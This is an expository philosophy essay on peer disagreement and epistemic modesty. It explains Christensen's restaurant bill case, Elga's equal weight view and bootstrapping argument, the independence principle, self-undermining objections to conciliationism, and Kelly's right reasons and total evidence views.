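# Peer disagreement and epistemic modesty: when to defer and when to take a stand

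## What is a disagreement between equals?

The epistemology of disagreement studies how a person's beliefs should respond when other people, who seem just as well placed to know, believe something else. Ancient sceptics recommended suspending judgment wherever a dispute remained unresolved, and the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that disagreeing with an equally trustworthy person should leave one neutral. Philosophers took up the subject as a group only in this century, and they mostly confine it to questions that have a right answer, which excludes matters of taste. For instance, historians still disagree about whether a wish to intimidate the Soviet Union played a part in Harry Truman's decision to drop the atomic bomb on Japan, but the question has a right answer whatever they think.

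Much of the recent debate starts from an example about a restaurant bill. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines five people at dinner who agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Two of them do the sum in their heads, and one becomes highly confident that each share is $43, the other that it is $45. The two have eaten out together for years, and they have been right equally often when their answers differed. Neither is especially tired tonight or has had noticeably more wine, and neither felt more or less sure of the sum than usual. In *Disagreement as Evidence*, Christensen retells the story with only two diners, who know their record because they used a calculator whenever they disagreed. How sure should the first diner be of $43 before they check tonight's sum?

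Philosophers measure how sure someone is of a claim with a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Before the friend spoke, the first diner might have had a credence of 0.9 that the share was $43. Credences capture changes that the word "believes" misses, since someone who drops from 0.95 to 0.8 still believes the share is $43. They also widen what counts as a disagreement. In a second example from Christensen, two meteorologists with the same training and data put the chance of rain tomorrow at 55% and 45%. They disagree in the technical sense because their credences differ, though in ordinary speech they hardly disagree.

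The figures on the bill, the tip rate and the number of people at the table are first-order evidence, meaning evidence that bears directly on the disputed claim. The friend's answer of "$45" is what philosophers call higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliably someone has judged the first-order evidence. It suggests that somebody, possibly the first diner, has made a mistake in working out the share from the bill. Christensen contrasts a weather report, which bears on whether it will rain, with a study showing that professors vastly overrate their own teaching, which gives a professor reason to distrust his high opinion of his classes. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, says that if a generally reasonable person believes something on the basis of certain evidence, that fact is itself some evidence about what the evidence supports. Like any evidence,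 it can mislead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, different authors understand the term in different ways, and an uncontested definition is hard to find.

It matters that both diners can see the bill. If only the friend had seen it, she would have figures the first diner lacked, and almost everyone would agree that he should rely on her answer. Philosophers stipulate shared evidence to rule out this easy reason to defer. He can then learn from her answer only that at least one of them has mishandled the evidence they share.

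### Two definitions of a peer

Philosophers call the two diners epistemic peers, a term Kelly takes from Gary Gutting. The term has two serious definitions, and two people can be peers under one but not the other.

Kelly defines two people as peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Read strictly, this definition would leave nobody with any peers. Kelly answers that equality here works like equality of height, where two people count as the same height by everyday standards even though a precise enough instrument would detect a difference. Croce, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, still calls peerhood a largely idealized notion, and that seems right for any question harder than calculating a restaurant bill.

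Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines a peer by expected accuracy instead of a list of traits. You count someone as a peer on a claim you are about to judge if you think that, supposing the two of you end up disagreeing about it, you are equally likely to be mistaken. Strengths and weaknesses can offset one another, so a slower colleague who has spent longer on the problem may be a peer. Peerhood also depends on your own estimate. Elga intends this, because people sometimes have misleading evidence about their advisers and can only be guided by the evidence they have. He objects to the other usage because a person might match you in intelligence, honesty and information while you still expected her to be the one in error whenever the two of you disagreed. He thinks it would be odd to call her your peer on that question.

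How could that happen? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) has a pair of examples. In the first, Danny and Janice have taken the same mathematics classes for years. When their homework answers have differed, Janice has been right 40% of the time, Danny 40%, and both have been wrong the remaining 20%. Danny now gets an answer to a new problem and learns that Janice got another. Nothing about her answer gives him any reason to revise his estimate of her. She was his peer before he heard it and she is his peer afterwards. (Equality here doesn't mean fifty-fifty, incidentally. Going by their record, Danny should expect his own answer to be right with probability 0.4, since they may both have blundered. The same goes for $43 and $45.)

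The second example concerns global warming. You are very confident that it is happening. You think Taylor is about as likely as you are to judge the matter correctly, because she knows the expert consensus as well as you do and respects it as much. You haven't heard her opinion, but if she turned out to deny that the planet is warming, you would put the chance that you were right and she was wrong at over 95%. So you regard Taylor as your equal on this question, but you would stop doing so if you learned that she disagreed with you.

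You can call someone your equal and still expect to be right in 95% of your disagreements, but only if the equality is approximate. Suppose you expect to disagree with someone like Taylor on one yes-or-no question in a hundred. If the odds in those disagreements are 95 to 5 in your favor, you alone are right on 0.95% of all questions and she alone is right on 0.05%. On the rest you are both right or both wrong, which adds the same amount to each record. Your overall chance of being right is therefore 0.9 percentage points higher than hers, for example 99% against 98.1%. Most people would call the two of you equals, yet that gap is enough to make the odds 19 to 1 when you disagree. If your overall chances were exactly the same, the odds in a disagreement would have to be even.

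Elga's definition is more useful to someone deciding how far to move, because it concerns the situation that person is in. But it has its own difficulty, which is when to make the estimate. Under the encyclopedia's definition, you make it after you have reached your view on warming, while under Elga's you make it before you think the question through or, if you did that long ago, with your reasoning about it set aside. The timing makes no difference at the restaurant, but it matters a lot with Taylor, because your confidence about the climate is what would make her look unreliable if she denied the warming. Much of the debate among philosophers of disagreement is about whether you are entitled to use that confidence against her.

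### Superiors, inferiors and strangers

Many disagreements are not between peers. On Elga's approach, a superior is someone you think is more likely than you to be right if the two of you disagree, and an inferior is someone you think is less likely. These ratings depend on the topic. Elga points out that you may count an adviser as a peer in arithmetic but as less than a peer in disputes about euthanasia.

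A person can fail to be your equal in two ways, which match the two halves of Kelly's definition. Christensen gives an everyday example of each. A friend thinks you probably had cereal this morning, but you vividly remember bacon and eggs, which is evidence she lacks. Another friend is convinced that her child is the best violinist in the school. You have both heard the child play many times, so your disagreement is more likely due to her being the child's mother than to a difference in evidence. You have little reason to revise your view in either case, but you should if the roles are reversed. Croce reports wide agreement that the worse-placed person should move toward the better-placed person's view. It is less settled whether they should defer fully, adopting the other's opinion in place of any assessment of their own, or treat it as one weighty consideration among others.

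You may also disagree with someone you know little about. Suppose a neighbour tells you that property taxes will not go up next year, you think they will, and you have no idea how closely she follows local politics. Croce suggests treating such a case like a disagreement with a peer, and the encyclopedia agrees, using an analogy with body weight. Hardly any two people weigh exactly the same, but if you cannot tell which is heavier, you may as well plan as though they were equal. Treating the neighbour as a peer is a sensible starting point, but you have much less evidence for it than the diners had from years of calculator checks, and her answer to one good question about the town budget could reasonably overturn it.

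### Believing, acting and seeming

People disagree about what to do as well as what to believe, and disagreements about what to do leave fewer options. The encyclopedia describes a doctor, Laksha, who must either keep a patient on medication or send her for surgery. Her colleagues are split, and all of them admit that it is a close call. Laksha can suspend judgment about which course is better, but if she puts off the decision, the patient does not have surgery today. Philosophers often restate a dispute about action as a dispute about a claim, such as "we ought to operate", for convenience, but Laksha must still choose what to do.

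A seemingly small change in credence can reverse such a choice. Christensen imagines two doctors in one practice who have studied the same patient and are weighing two theories of the symptoms. The first doctor gives theory A 65% and theory B 35%, and the second gives the opposite figures. Each theory calls for a different treatment, and the treatment for A is excruciating. Because the patient's life is at stake, Christensen says, the first doctor should clearly prescribe the treatment for A. But suppose he moves halfway toward his colleague, to 50%, and the two treatments are equally effective when matched to the right theory. Then both offer the same chance of survival, so he should avoid the excruciating one. A person can also act on an answer without believing it. If the two diners each put down $45, they have paid their share whichever of them was right, and neither has had to concede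 that the other's figure was correct.

A person's impression, the credence he would hold on his own reading of the evidence, can differ from his all-things-considered credence, which also takes into account what other people think. Suppose the first diner lowers his credence in $43 after hearing his friend, then runs through the sum again and still gets $43. His all-things-considered credence has fallen, but his impression is the same as before. The encyclopedia discusses a visual counterpart, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. One line still looks longer even to a person who has measured them and knows that they match.

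The two can be hard to keep apart in practice. Christensen defends conciliationism, the view that you should move substantially toward a peer's opinion when you learn that they disagree with you. Many able philosophers reject this view. In an interview with 3:16 AM, he said their dissent had made him significantly less confident of it, but he suspected he was still "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be." The distinction also matters to anyone who collects opinions. If ten people have already shifted toward the majority before they state their credences, an eleventh person who treats those credences as independent readings of the evidence counts the majority more than once.

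Outside the restaurant there is often no calculator to settle the matter, the other side may be a whole profession, and something may depend on the answer. A reasoner then has to decide when to adopt the prevailing view and when to rely on an argument that few people accept. Conciliationists favour moving substantially toward a peer's view, and the equal weight view, their strongest common position, gives the peer's judgment the same weight as one's own. Steadfast views allow a person, at least sometimes, to keep a credence unchanged after a peer disagrees. On the version that Kelly defended in his paper, who may do so typically depends on who has read the evidence correctly. The justificationist view allows it only for people whose grounds were very strong to begin with, as when a dinner companion denies that three and three make six. The total evidence view has each person weigh the original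 evidence together with the fact that the peer read it differently. Strong epistemic modesty goes furthest, letting the opinions of peers and experts largely determine one's credence, however the arguments look to oneself. It invites a worry, which Elga mentions, that one might as well settle controversial questions by sending out a poll.

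## Why should an equal's disagreement change your mind?

The diner who got $43 knew before his friend spoke that he sometimes gets sums wrong, and presumably he allowed for that when he settled on a credence of 0.9. Conciliationists reply that her answer should still make a difference, because it gives him evidence that one of them has actually made a mistake.

Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, illustrates the point with two copy-editors, you and Rory, who count the errors in the same articles. Suppose that you agree and are both right on 80% of articles, agree and are both wrong on 10%, and disagree on the remaining 10%, with each of you right half the time. Before comparing counts, you should be 85% confident in yours. (Justin says 80%, but that leaves out the 5% of articles on which you alone are right.) You then announce 76 errors and Rory announces 70. This article is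 therefore among the 10% on which you disagree, where each of you is right half the time, so your confidence should fall to 50%. You already knew that Rory might disagree, but you had no reason to think she would disagree about this article.

### The equal weight view

Elga turns this kind of reasoning into a general rule. When you learn that an adviser disagrees with you, your credence that you are right should equal the credence you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in a disagreement of this sort. He also gives a version for credences in the disputed claim itself, which one can write as

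P_new(H) = P_prior(H | C)

H is the claim, and C is whatever you have learned about how you and your adviser each came to judge it. P_prior is your state of opinion setting aside your own reasoning about H and your knowledge of what the adviser concluded. If you rated her as a peer and nothing unusual has happened since, your credence that you are right should be 50%. Despite its name, the rule also covers superiors and inferiors, and it does not require averaging two credences.

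How confident you should be depends on the circumstances in C. Suppose the evening turns very hot, and you know that your friend, unlike you, can't think straight in the heat. If beforehand you would have given yourself an 80% chance of being right in a hot-weather disagreement, you should give yourself 80% now, even though you are equals on a cool night. Elga would also let you count how much coffee each of you has drunk, how sure each of you felt, and whether the sum involves carrying a lot of ones, if your friend tends to forget them. But you may not count the steps by which you reached your own answer. If C included those, you would have to redo the sum to apply the rule, and the rule would require only that you update on all your evidence.

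Elga's main argument for the rule concerns disagreements that nobody ever checks. You and a friend watch a race between two horses, having agreed beforehand that you are equally good judges of races. You become confident that Horse A won, and she becomes just as confident that Horse B did. Suppose you could reasonably remain 70% confident that you were right. You would then think it likely that you had judged this race correctly and she had not. That would give you some evidence that you are the better judge, even though you have learned only that the two of you disagree.

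Now suppose you disagree about 100 races, nobody tells you any of the results, and you may be 70% confident each time. You should expect to have been right about 70 times and your friend about 30. If the races are separate chances, the probability that you have the better record is above 99.99%. You could therefore become almost certain that you are the better judge just by comparing her answers with yours and marking most of hers wrong. She could do the same with the same list and become almost certain that she is. Elga thinks this is plainly absurd, and a credence of 50% avoids it. (A credence of 30% doesn't, since you would then talk yourself into being the worse judge.)

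Philosophers call this sort of procedure bootstrapping. The name comes from an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a reliable method can give you knowledge even if you don't know it is reliable. If reliabilism is true, you could look at a red wall, come to know that it is red, and conclude that your colour vision had worked on that occasion. After enough walls, you would have used nothing but your vision to show that your vision was reliable.

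Some philosophers would let you bootstrap, treating the disagreement itself as evidence that you are the better judge, but only if you had in fact judged better than your friend. Elga replies that even then, comparing verdicts gives you no evidence that you are better. This is convincing for the horse race, where neither of you can point to anything beyond how the finish looked. It is less obviously right when you have both reasoned from shared documents, because whoever reasoned well can point to the documents.

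Enoch, another critic of the equal weight view, accepts some bootstrapping. According to Justin, he argues that you can only deliberate from your own beliefs, so if you believe there are 76 errors, then from your point of view there are 76 and your colleague has miscounted. Enoch thinks that refusing to trust your abilities any further than their record supports leads quickly to scepticism, which is worse than bootstrapping. Justin replies that you can trust your faculties in general, knowing that they sometimes fail, and still take seriously the evidence that one of you has failed this time. Rory's count is evidence of an actual error, whereas Enoch's worry about scepticism concerns only the possibility of one.

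### The independence principle

You can bootstrap only if you are allowed to use your own answer to grade your friend's, which the independence principle forbids. In Christensen's formulation, you must assess how much another person's belief should count without relying on the reasoning behind your own initial belief. The diner can't argue that his friend, who is usually as good at sums as he is, must have made a mistake tonight because the share is $43 and she says $45, but he can point out that she has had more wine than he has, since that doesn't depend on his calculation.

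The principle only limits which reasons he can use to discount her view. It supports conciliation only if his remaining information about her, such as their calculator checks over the years, gives him strong reason to think she is as likely to be right as he is.

If she had said $450, nobody would think he should be torn between that and $43, but his most obvious reason for dismissing her would be that he had done the sum. He would have another reason in this case, since one person's share can't exceed the whole bill and he can see the total without working out the tip. Elga discusses a similar pair of answers, $28 and $280 for a modest dinner, and gives a more general reply. Before the bill came, you would have said that if your friend's answer struck you as insane, she was probably the one who had made a mistake. You can know this about your own reactions without calculating tonight's share,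 so you are entitled to use it when her answer does strike you as insane.

Suppose, Elga adds, that she finds your answer equally insane, and that in past disagreements like this each of you has had to concede about half the time. Then you should go back to 50%, which seems right. But the reply works best where people have had a chance to find out how reliable their sense of absurdity is. In disputes about religion or taxation, each side often finds the other's conclusion absurd, and almost none of these disputes has ever been settled by a check as decisive as a calculator.

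Christensen describes a variant without the absurdity. The diner works out the share on paper, then by a different method, then several times on a reliable calculator, and gets $43 every time. His friend, who also seemed to be writing down figures and using a calculator, says she got $45 every time. Many people feel that he should hardly change his view. Critics of the independence principle say that he suspects something has gone wrong with her only because he is sure of $43.

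Christensen thinks he can justify the suspicion in another way. Two clear-headed people who check that thoroughly will almost never get different answers. So when two people claim to have done so, one of them is probably joking, lying or mentally impaired. The diner can rule out many of these explanations for himself much more firmly than he can for her, since he knows, for instance, that he isn't joking. He should therefore think that her answer is more likely to be the wrong one, and nothing in this argument depends on $43 being correct. (She can use the same argument about him, as each of them knows more about their own sincerity than about the other's.)

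### The man who denied the Black Death

Kelly has a counterexample that is harder to handle, involving someone who denies the Holocaust. Justin's version uses the Black Death instead. Rory has lunch with Max, an editor whom she regards as her equal in ordinary historical knowledge, and mentions an article she has read about the Black Death. Max, who isn't visibly drunk or tired, says he doesn't believe it ever happened. Rory would naturally reason that it did happen, so Max is wrong, but the independence principle forbids exactly that reasoning.

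In a 2011 paper that Justin summarises, Christensen gives the same answer as he does for the careful diner. An honest mistake about whether the Black Death happened is so unlikely that Rory should look for another explanation. Max may be joking, or he may have lost a silly bet and have to say it. Rory can discount what he says on those grounds without appealing to the history. Kelly objects that real people don't reason in this roundabout way. Justin rejects this objection because question-begging reasoning can feel natural too. Lord, who wrote what he called an obituary for conciliationism, has a better objection. He grants that the principle lets Rory reach the correct verdict in one way, but he thinks it is false because it rules out another perfectly good way, citing her overwhelming evidence that the plague occurred.

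Christensen's answer also depends on Max being insincere or impaired, and people who deny well-documented events are often neither. Suppose Max stays for an hour, sober and sincere, and explains his position. As Rory rules out each alternative explanation for their disagreement, the independence principle requires her to move closer to 50% on whether the Black Death happened. She might say that cranks have influenced him, but she considers them cranks because of what they deny, so her reply isn't independent of the dispute.

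Justin proposes restricting the principle so that a reason for dismissing a dissenter need only avoid the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. Rory took Max to be her equal in common historical knowledge, so she must set aside what everybody learns at school. But she has also read the article, a reliable source that goes beyond common knowledge, and she has no reason to think that Max knows anything comparable, so she may use the article against him. If they were both plague specialists, the disagreement would call much more of her reasoning into question, and she would have to set that aside too.

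The restriction deals well with a case that Justin adapts from Moon. A reliable source tells Rory a single conjunction, that David is at the party and that Peter's beliefs about where David is are unreliable. She infers that David is at the party. Peter then tells her that David stayed at home, and she dismisses him because of what the source said about him. This is surely reasonable, but the original principle forbids it because she has used the same conjunction to form her belief and to discredit Peter. Justin's version permits it because Peter disagrees only about where David is, which doesn't undermine what Rory heard about Peter.

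It works less well for Max. Justin admits in a footnote that if Max has read the same article, and is as good a reader as Rory, she can no longer cite it against him. The verdict Justin wanted to avoid then follows. The restriction helped Rory because she had evidence that Max lacked, and almost everyone already agreed that this is a reason to discount someone. Justin also leaves open what counts as common knowledge, for example whether it includes something that Rory vividly remembers from school. Lord's objection therefore still stands for a denier who has read everything that Rory has.

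### Would any opinions be left?

Most people with opinions on politics or philosophy know of intelligent, well-informed people who disagree with them. If they count those people as peers, the equal weight view seems to require them to give up nearly all of these opinions. Suppose you and nine peers hold ten incompatible positions on free will. You would have to think it 90% likely that you were wrong. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness.

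Some conciliationists accept much of this conclusion. As Christensen describes their argument, reliable methods of inquiry tend to produce agreement, but philosophers still disagree about the important questions, so philosophers in general are not forming their beliefs reliably. A philosopher with no special reason to think herself an exception therefore shouldn't be confident about those questions.

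Elga instead argues that the conclusion doesn't follow, because you have fewer peers than you think. Suppose you and a friend get different answers when you multiply 5,243,324 by 922. You can rate her as a peer based on her training and past results, which don't depend on the answer to this problem. He contrasts this with Ann and Beth, who have opposite political outlooks and disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have already discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether a correct ethical theory would give rights a prominent place. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these. So even setting aside her reasoning about abortion, Ann expects Beth to be wrong if they disagree about it. Beth is therefore not her peer on this question, and the equal weight view does not require Ann to suspend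 judgment. If Ann thinks Beth has been wrong often enough, Beth's dissent should even make Ann more confident.

Elga considers the objection that this seems to let you listen only to people who already agree with you. He replies that Ann should still hear Beth's arguments with an open mind, since his rule only concerns how far the bare fact of Beth's disagreement should move her. He also points out that few people follow their political or scientific camp on everything. A friend who differs from you a little on related matters may be almost your peer on a new question, and her disagreement about it should then move you a fair way. Elga thinks this is much further than most people move.

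A stronger version of the complaint is that Ann has no right to mark Beth down for her views on souls and infants, because they dispute those too. Ann should set aside the whole cluster of questions as one large disagreement. Elga replies that Ann would then have no definite opinion of Beth. He compares this to asking what you think of Jennifer Lopez, setting aside the fact that the Earth exists. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but whether Ann thinks mathematical ability makes for good moral judgment depends on her own moral outlook. Elga concludes that the equal weight view gives no verdict about the cluster. Christensen doubts this, because if Ann thinks that honesty, intelligence and familiarity with the arguments are mostly what it takes to answer hard questions, she can rate Beth on those without going into anything they dispute.

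Elga's reply does, to a considerable extent, let people dismiss those who disagree with them again. The bootstrapping argument was supposed to show that you can't demote a friend by counting up your disagreements and assuming that she made most of the mistakes. Ann's low opinion of Beth rests on such a count, since nobody has checked who was right about souls. Elga can say that Ann isn't demoting Beth, because she never had a determinate opinion of Beth as an equal across the whole cluster of questions. But suppose that Ann had first met Beth as a clever stranger, rated her a peer on each question, and learned her views one at a time. On the equal weight view, Ann should have moved to about 50% on souls, then on infants, and so on, and by the time they reached abortion she would have had no list of Beth's errors to use. It is hard to see why learning of the disagreements all at once should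 leave her free to keep her opinions.

If the equal weight view doesn't settle what Ann should do about the cluster, then it doesn't require her to suspend judgment, but she can't cite it as a reason to stay confident either. Whether she may stay confident then depends on which of two rules we adopt. Christensen brings out the difference by imagining someone who earnestly challenges nearly all of your beliefs, including your belief that you are a reliable thinker. Once you set aside everything in dispute, you have no grounds for thinking that you are more likely to be right than he is. If you must become less confident unless you have independent grounds for discounting him, you end up doubting almost everything. Christensen suggests that you should become less confident only to the extent that you have strong independent grounds for thinking that he is likely to be right. You have none,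 so you can keep your beliefs.

His suggestion blocks the sceptic, but it also means that someone who disagrees with you about everything can count for less than someone who disagrees about one thing. Elga accepts something similar. He says that if Ann and Beth shared most of their outlook and differed only on abortion and a few related questions, Ann might well have to regard Beth as a peer and give her view significant weight. He adds that such cases are a small portion of the disagreements about hotly disputed matters, but gives no evidence. Many factual controversies look more like this narrower kind of dispute. One of his own examples is whether the death penalty deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s, and a person could judge a colleague's skill with crime statistics without first settling whether executions are just.

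### Disagreement about disagreement

Philosophers disagree about conciliationism too. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, reprints a 2007 note that shows why this is awkward for the view. Apollo, newly convinced of the equal weight view, is going to a baseball game with Telemachus. They have heard the same rumours about whether an injured star will play. Apollo's credence that he will is 0.7, which is what the evidence supports, and Telemachus's is 0.3, so Apollo moves to 0.5. A friend, Tom, then persuades Telemachus of Kelly's steadfast view, which lets whoever read the evidence correctly keep their credence. Apollo considers Tom and Telemachus the philosophical equals of himself and the friend who converted him. By his own theory, his credence in the equal weight view should therefore drop to 0.5 as well.

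If two experts whom he trusted equally recommended credences of 0.5 and 0.7 about the injured player, he would settle on 0.6. He now trusts two theories equally, one supporting a credence of 0.5 and the other 0.7, so he has reason to adopt 0.6. But he has that reason only because he followed the equal weight view, under which his credence should be 0.5.

Elga came to think that this kind of problem was fatal, and concluded that "conciliatory views stand refuted". His 2010 paper, which Christensen quotes at length in *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (2013), generalises the problem to any method of forming beliefs. Suppose a method prescribes one response to seeing lightning and then a rainbow, but also requires anyone who sees lightning to switch to a rival method, which prescribes a different response. Nobody can follow both instructions. A philosophical consensus in favour of conciliationism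 wouldn't help, because the rule would still give conflicting instructions for the possible situation in which experts rejected it.

He kept most of the view but made an exception for the correct way to respond to disagreement. He held that you should conciliate about almost everything else, but on that subject you should be certain, with a credence of 1. He denied that the exception was arbitrary, arguing that every fundamental rule must be dogmatic about its own correctness to be consistent.

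Weatherson finds the exception "back to front". Suppose everyone knows that a basket contains two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. One person concludes that it holds four pieces of fruit, and another says five. Two more people, one of whom is right, disagree about how the first two should respond to each other. On Elga's view, the person who said four should give some ground, even though her answer follows immediately from what she knows. Whoever is right about the theory of disagreement has had to weigh intricate arguments on both sides, yet he should give none. Surely the person who said four is entitled to stand firm, if anyone is.

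Christensen grants that the exception has a general rationale and so isn't ad hoc, but he finds it unsatisfying. A philosopher who accepted it would have reached it through the same sort of thinking that leads her into mistakes elsewhere. To be certain she was right when philosophers she considers abler disagree, she would have to believe either that her thinking is unusually reliable on this one topic or that she was lucky. Her only basis for believing either is the arguments that the others reject.

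Weintraub, in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, adds that the need for consistency doesn't justify exempting a rule from its own test. She uses a comparison that Elga borrowed from the philosopher David Lewis. You shouldn't rely on a consumer magazine that recommends a rival over itself, but the publishers can't fix this by stipulating that theirs is the best. It has to come out best on the tests they apply to everything else, and the equal weight view does badly on its own test.

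### Living with the conflict

Even if the exception fails, conciliationists have a reply. Christensen points out that the argument from self-defeat would refute far more than conciliationism. Suppose you reach a conclusion about a complicated question after ten minutes' thought, then learn that many people, most of them smarter than you, have thought long and hard about it and all concluded the opposite. It would be very odd to deny that you should become less confident. But a rule requiring this would also require you, in some possible situations, to lose confidence in the rule itself. The same goes for the rule that you should trust a conclusion less after learning that you were drugged when you reached it. Only a rule of never giving way would escape the argument. Weintraub responds that the argument isn't made unsound by applying to other rules too, and that somebody still has to find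 the fault in it.

Christensen traces the contradiction to an extra assumption, that a person's credence in a claim should fit his opinion of what the evidence supports. Without it, Apollo could lose confidence in the equal weight view and still apply it consistently, keeping his credence about the player at 0.5 while suspecting that some other figure was more reasonable. That seems wrong, and a conciliationist can't easily drop the assumption that rules it out. If suspecting that you had misread the evidence had no bearing on how confident you should be, a friend's answer of $45 would give you no reason to doubt your answer of $43.

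Christensen concludes that two sound ideals sometimes conflict. You should respect evidence that you have made a mistake, and your confidence should match what you think your evidence supports. When you have good evidence against a rule that happens to be correct, you can't meet both ideals. He thinks accepting this conflict is better than giving up modesty altogether. A doctor who is confident in a diagnosis may discover that she is severely short of sleep, that she is on drugs that distort judgment, and that many sober colleagues have reached a different diagnosis from the same tests. Someone who rejected all modesty would have to call her rational if she stayed just as confident.

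If disagreement can make it rational to change your mind, there may be no tidy general account of rational belief. A person might prove a logical truth, hear from an expert logician that it isn't one, and reasonably lower her credence below 1, even though the laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth.

Weintraub thinks that conciliationists can avoid the conflict by doing things in the right order. A driver who suspects that his brakes are faulty should check them before he sets off, and a reasoner who doubts her rule for handling disagreement should settle how far to trust it before applying it to anything else. Suppose she began certain of the equal weight view, and her opponent is equally certain that one should never move. Let c be her credence in the equal weight view after hearing him. If the equal weight view is right, she should now have a credence of 0.5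 in it. If her opponent is right, she should have stayed at 1. Weighting each recommendation by how likely it is to be the correct one gives

c = 0.5c + 1(1 − c)

and so c = 2/3. Weintraub takes this solution from a blog post by Matt Weiner. Weatherson had argued that no figure could be stable, because after each compromise she would again face an opponent who hadn't moved, and would have to compromise again, from 0.5 to 0.25 and on toward zero. Weintraub answers that she has already counted her opponent's dissent. Counting it again would be like changing your mind a second time because you reread the same newspaper.

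Weintraub is right about the double counting, and, as she says, a credence of 2/3 may be enough for belief. But the reasoner now has to apply Weintraub's weakened rule to other disputes. If she and a peer start out certain of opposite answers, she no longer meets him halfway but ends with a credence of 2/3 in her own answer. Weintraub welcomes this as good news for people who like having opinions. In the restaurant case, though, the rule would leave the diner favouring $43 by two to one, and the case was persuasive because intuitively he should favour neither answer. Weatherson made a similar complaint about his own example, that although people find it plausible to go halfway toward a peer, nobody finds it plausible to stop short by a fraction that depends on the state of philosophical opinion. The bootstrapping problem also returns, because someone who stays at 2/3 through 100 unchecked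 disagreements should expect to have been right in about 67 of them.

Dixon's *No Hope for Conciliationism* (2024) renewed the attack. As Justin presents the argument, peers who recognise that they disagree about a claim should suspend belief in it. Peers recognise that they disagree about conciliationism, so they should suspend belief in it. Dixon then extends this to any defence of the view. A defence succeeds only if peers accept its premises and reasoning, and some of them almost certainly won't.

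Justin replies that Dixon relies on a version of conciliationism on which you either believe something or suspend belief. If you think in terms of credences, or degrees of confidence, a disagreement needn't leave you undecided. If most of your peers are fairly confident of a view and a few strongly reject it, you can give everyone equal weight and still end up fairly confident. For example, if eight of ten peers have a credence of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1, the average is 0.66. The same applies to the premises of a defence, so a disputed premise can still be usable.

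This shows that Dixon's general claim is too strong, but it helps conciliationists only if opinion actually favors their view. Justin says that the view has had a largely negative reception since its early years, though Christensen had earlier judged that opinion was split roughly evenly. The point also doesn't answer Elga's argument, which requires only a possible situation in which most experts reject the view. Justin claims only that conciliationism remains a live working hypothesis.

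None of this gives the diner a reason to stay at 0.9. He changed his mind because of his friend's record with the calculator, and he can see that it counts against his answer without any theory of disagreement. Even the total evidence view gives a peer's opinion some weight. The equal weight view does less well as a general theory, because anyone who accepts it must, for now, also doubt it. The independence principle still needs a wording that would let Rory keep believing in the Black Death, even if Max disagrees and has read everything she has, without also letting Ann dismiss Beth's opinion.

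## When may you hold your ground against an equal?

Suppose the share of the bill really is $43. The diner who got that answer worked it out correctly and his friend did not, yet on the equal weight view both should move to 50% confidence. Defenders of steadfastness think a diner who reasoned correctly can have a reason to stay closer to his original confidence. They disagree about what that reason is, and some of the proposed reasons would apply equally to his friend.

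### Getting the evidence right

In his first paper on disagreement, Kelly argued that once you have examined the evidence and arguments thoroughly, a peer's strong disagreement does not by itself make it less rational to keep your belief. Whether you may hold your ground depends on which of you judged the evidence correctly. Elga named this the right reasons view.

Conciliationists appeal to the symmetry between peers. They argue that if you are no cleverer than your friend and no better informed, nothing entitles you to prefer your own answer. Kelly replies that the symmetry may last only until you both assess the evidence. If your friend misjudges it and you don't, that difference bears on whose judgment deserves credit. You needn't think you are the better judge in general, because equals can perform differently on a given occasion, as when one of two equally strong chess players wins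 a game easily.

Kelly also doubted that it matters whether anyone actually disagrees. If a tyrant ended a controversy by killing everyone on one side, the survivors would have no better reasons for their view than before. Kelly's other example used Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about whether to take one box or two when someone has probably predicted your choice. Philosophers are split on it, but he imagined a world with exactly the same arguments where everyone who has studied the puzzle happens to favour one box. He thought a student there should reach the same conclusion as she would in our world, since she could reflect that equally able people might have favoured two.

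The tyrant's survivors would have agreed whatever the arguments were like, so their agreement is no evidence about which arguments are better. But if many able people work through the same arguments separately and all reach the same conclusion, their agreement is some evidence. As with the two copy-editors, people's actual verdicts provide evidence that merely possible verdicts don't.

A more common objection is that neither party can tell who is right. The friend who got $45 also thinks she has done the sum correctly, so if both diners try to follow the right reasons view, both will keep their answers. Kelly accepts that people are extremely fallible about what their evidence supports. His claim is about which of them is being reasonable, and on any plausible view a person can be unreasonable without noticing. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't explain why the diner who is right should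 ignore a warning from someone who is right as often as he is.

By 2010 Kelly had changed his mind. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, he imagines a mathematician who proves a well-known conjecture on her own. Her proof is sound, and she is rightly almost certain of it. She then shows it to her colleagues one at a time, making sure they don't influence each other, and they all say it is unsound. It would be unreasonable for her to remain almost certain, even though they are all mistaken. And if their verdicts together should lower her confidence, the first should have lowered it a little. If she could reasonably give the first verdict no weight, she would be just as confident when she reached the second colleague, and the same reasoning would let her dismiss every verdict after that.

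### Counting both the evidence and the opinions

On Kelly's later position, the total evidence view, your confidence should depend on both the original evidence and what your peers made of it. Suppose the evidence you share with a peer supports a credence of 0.2 in some hypothesis, and you give it 0.2 while your peer gives it 0.8. On the equal weight view, you should both move to 0.5, whatever the evidence was. Kelly thinks 0.5 would be fine for someone who knew only the two credences. But you also have the evidence, and he finds it mysterious that it should stop mattering once two people have formed opinions about it.

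Kelly would have you both end up somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. The answer moves up from 0.2 because your two opposed opinions are now part of the evidence, and together they favour neither side. He thinks there is no formula for how far to move. Sometimes the rest of the evidence is so strong that the opinions hardly count, and on his view that is enough to explain why you may dismiss the friend who puts one share of the bill at $450.

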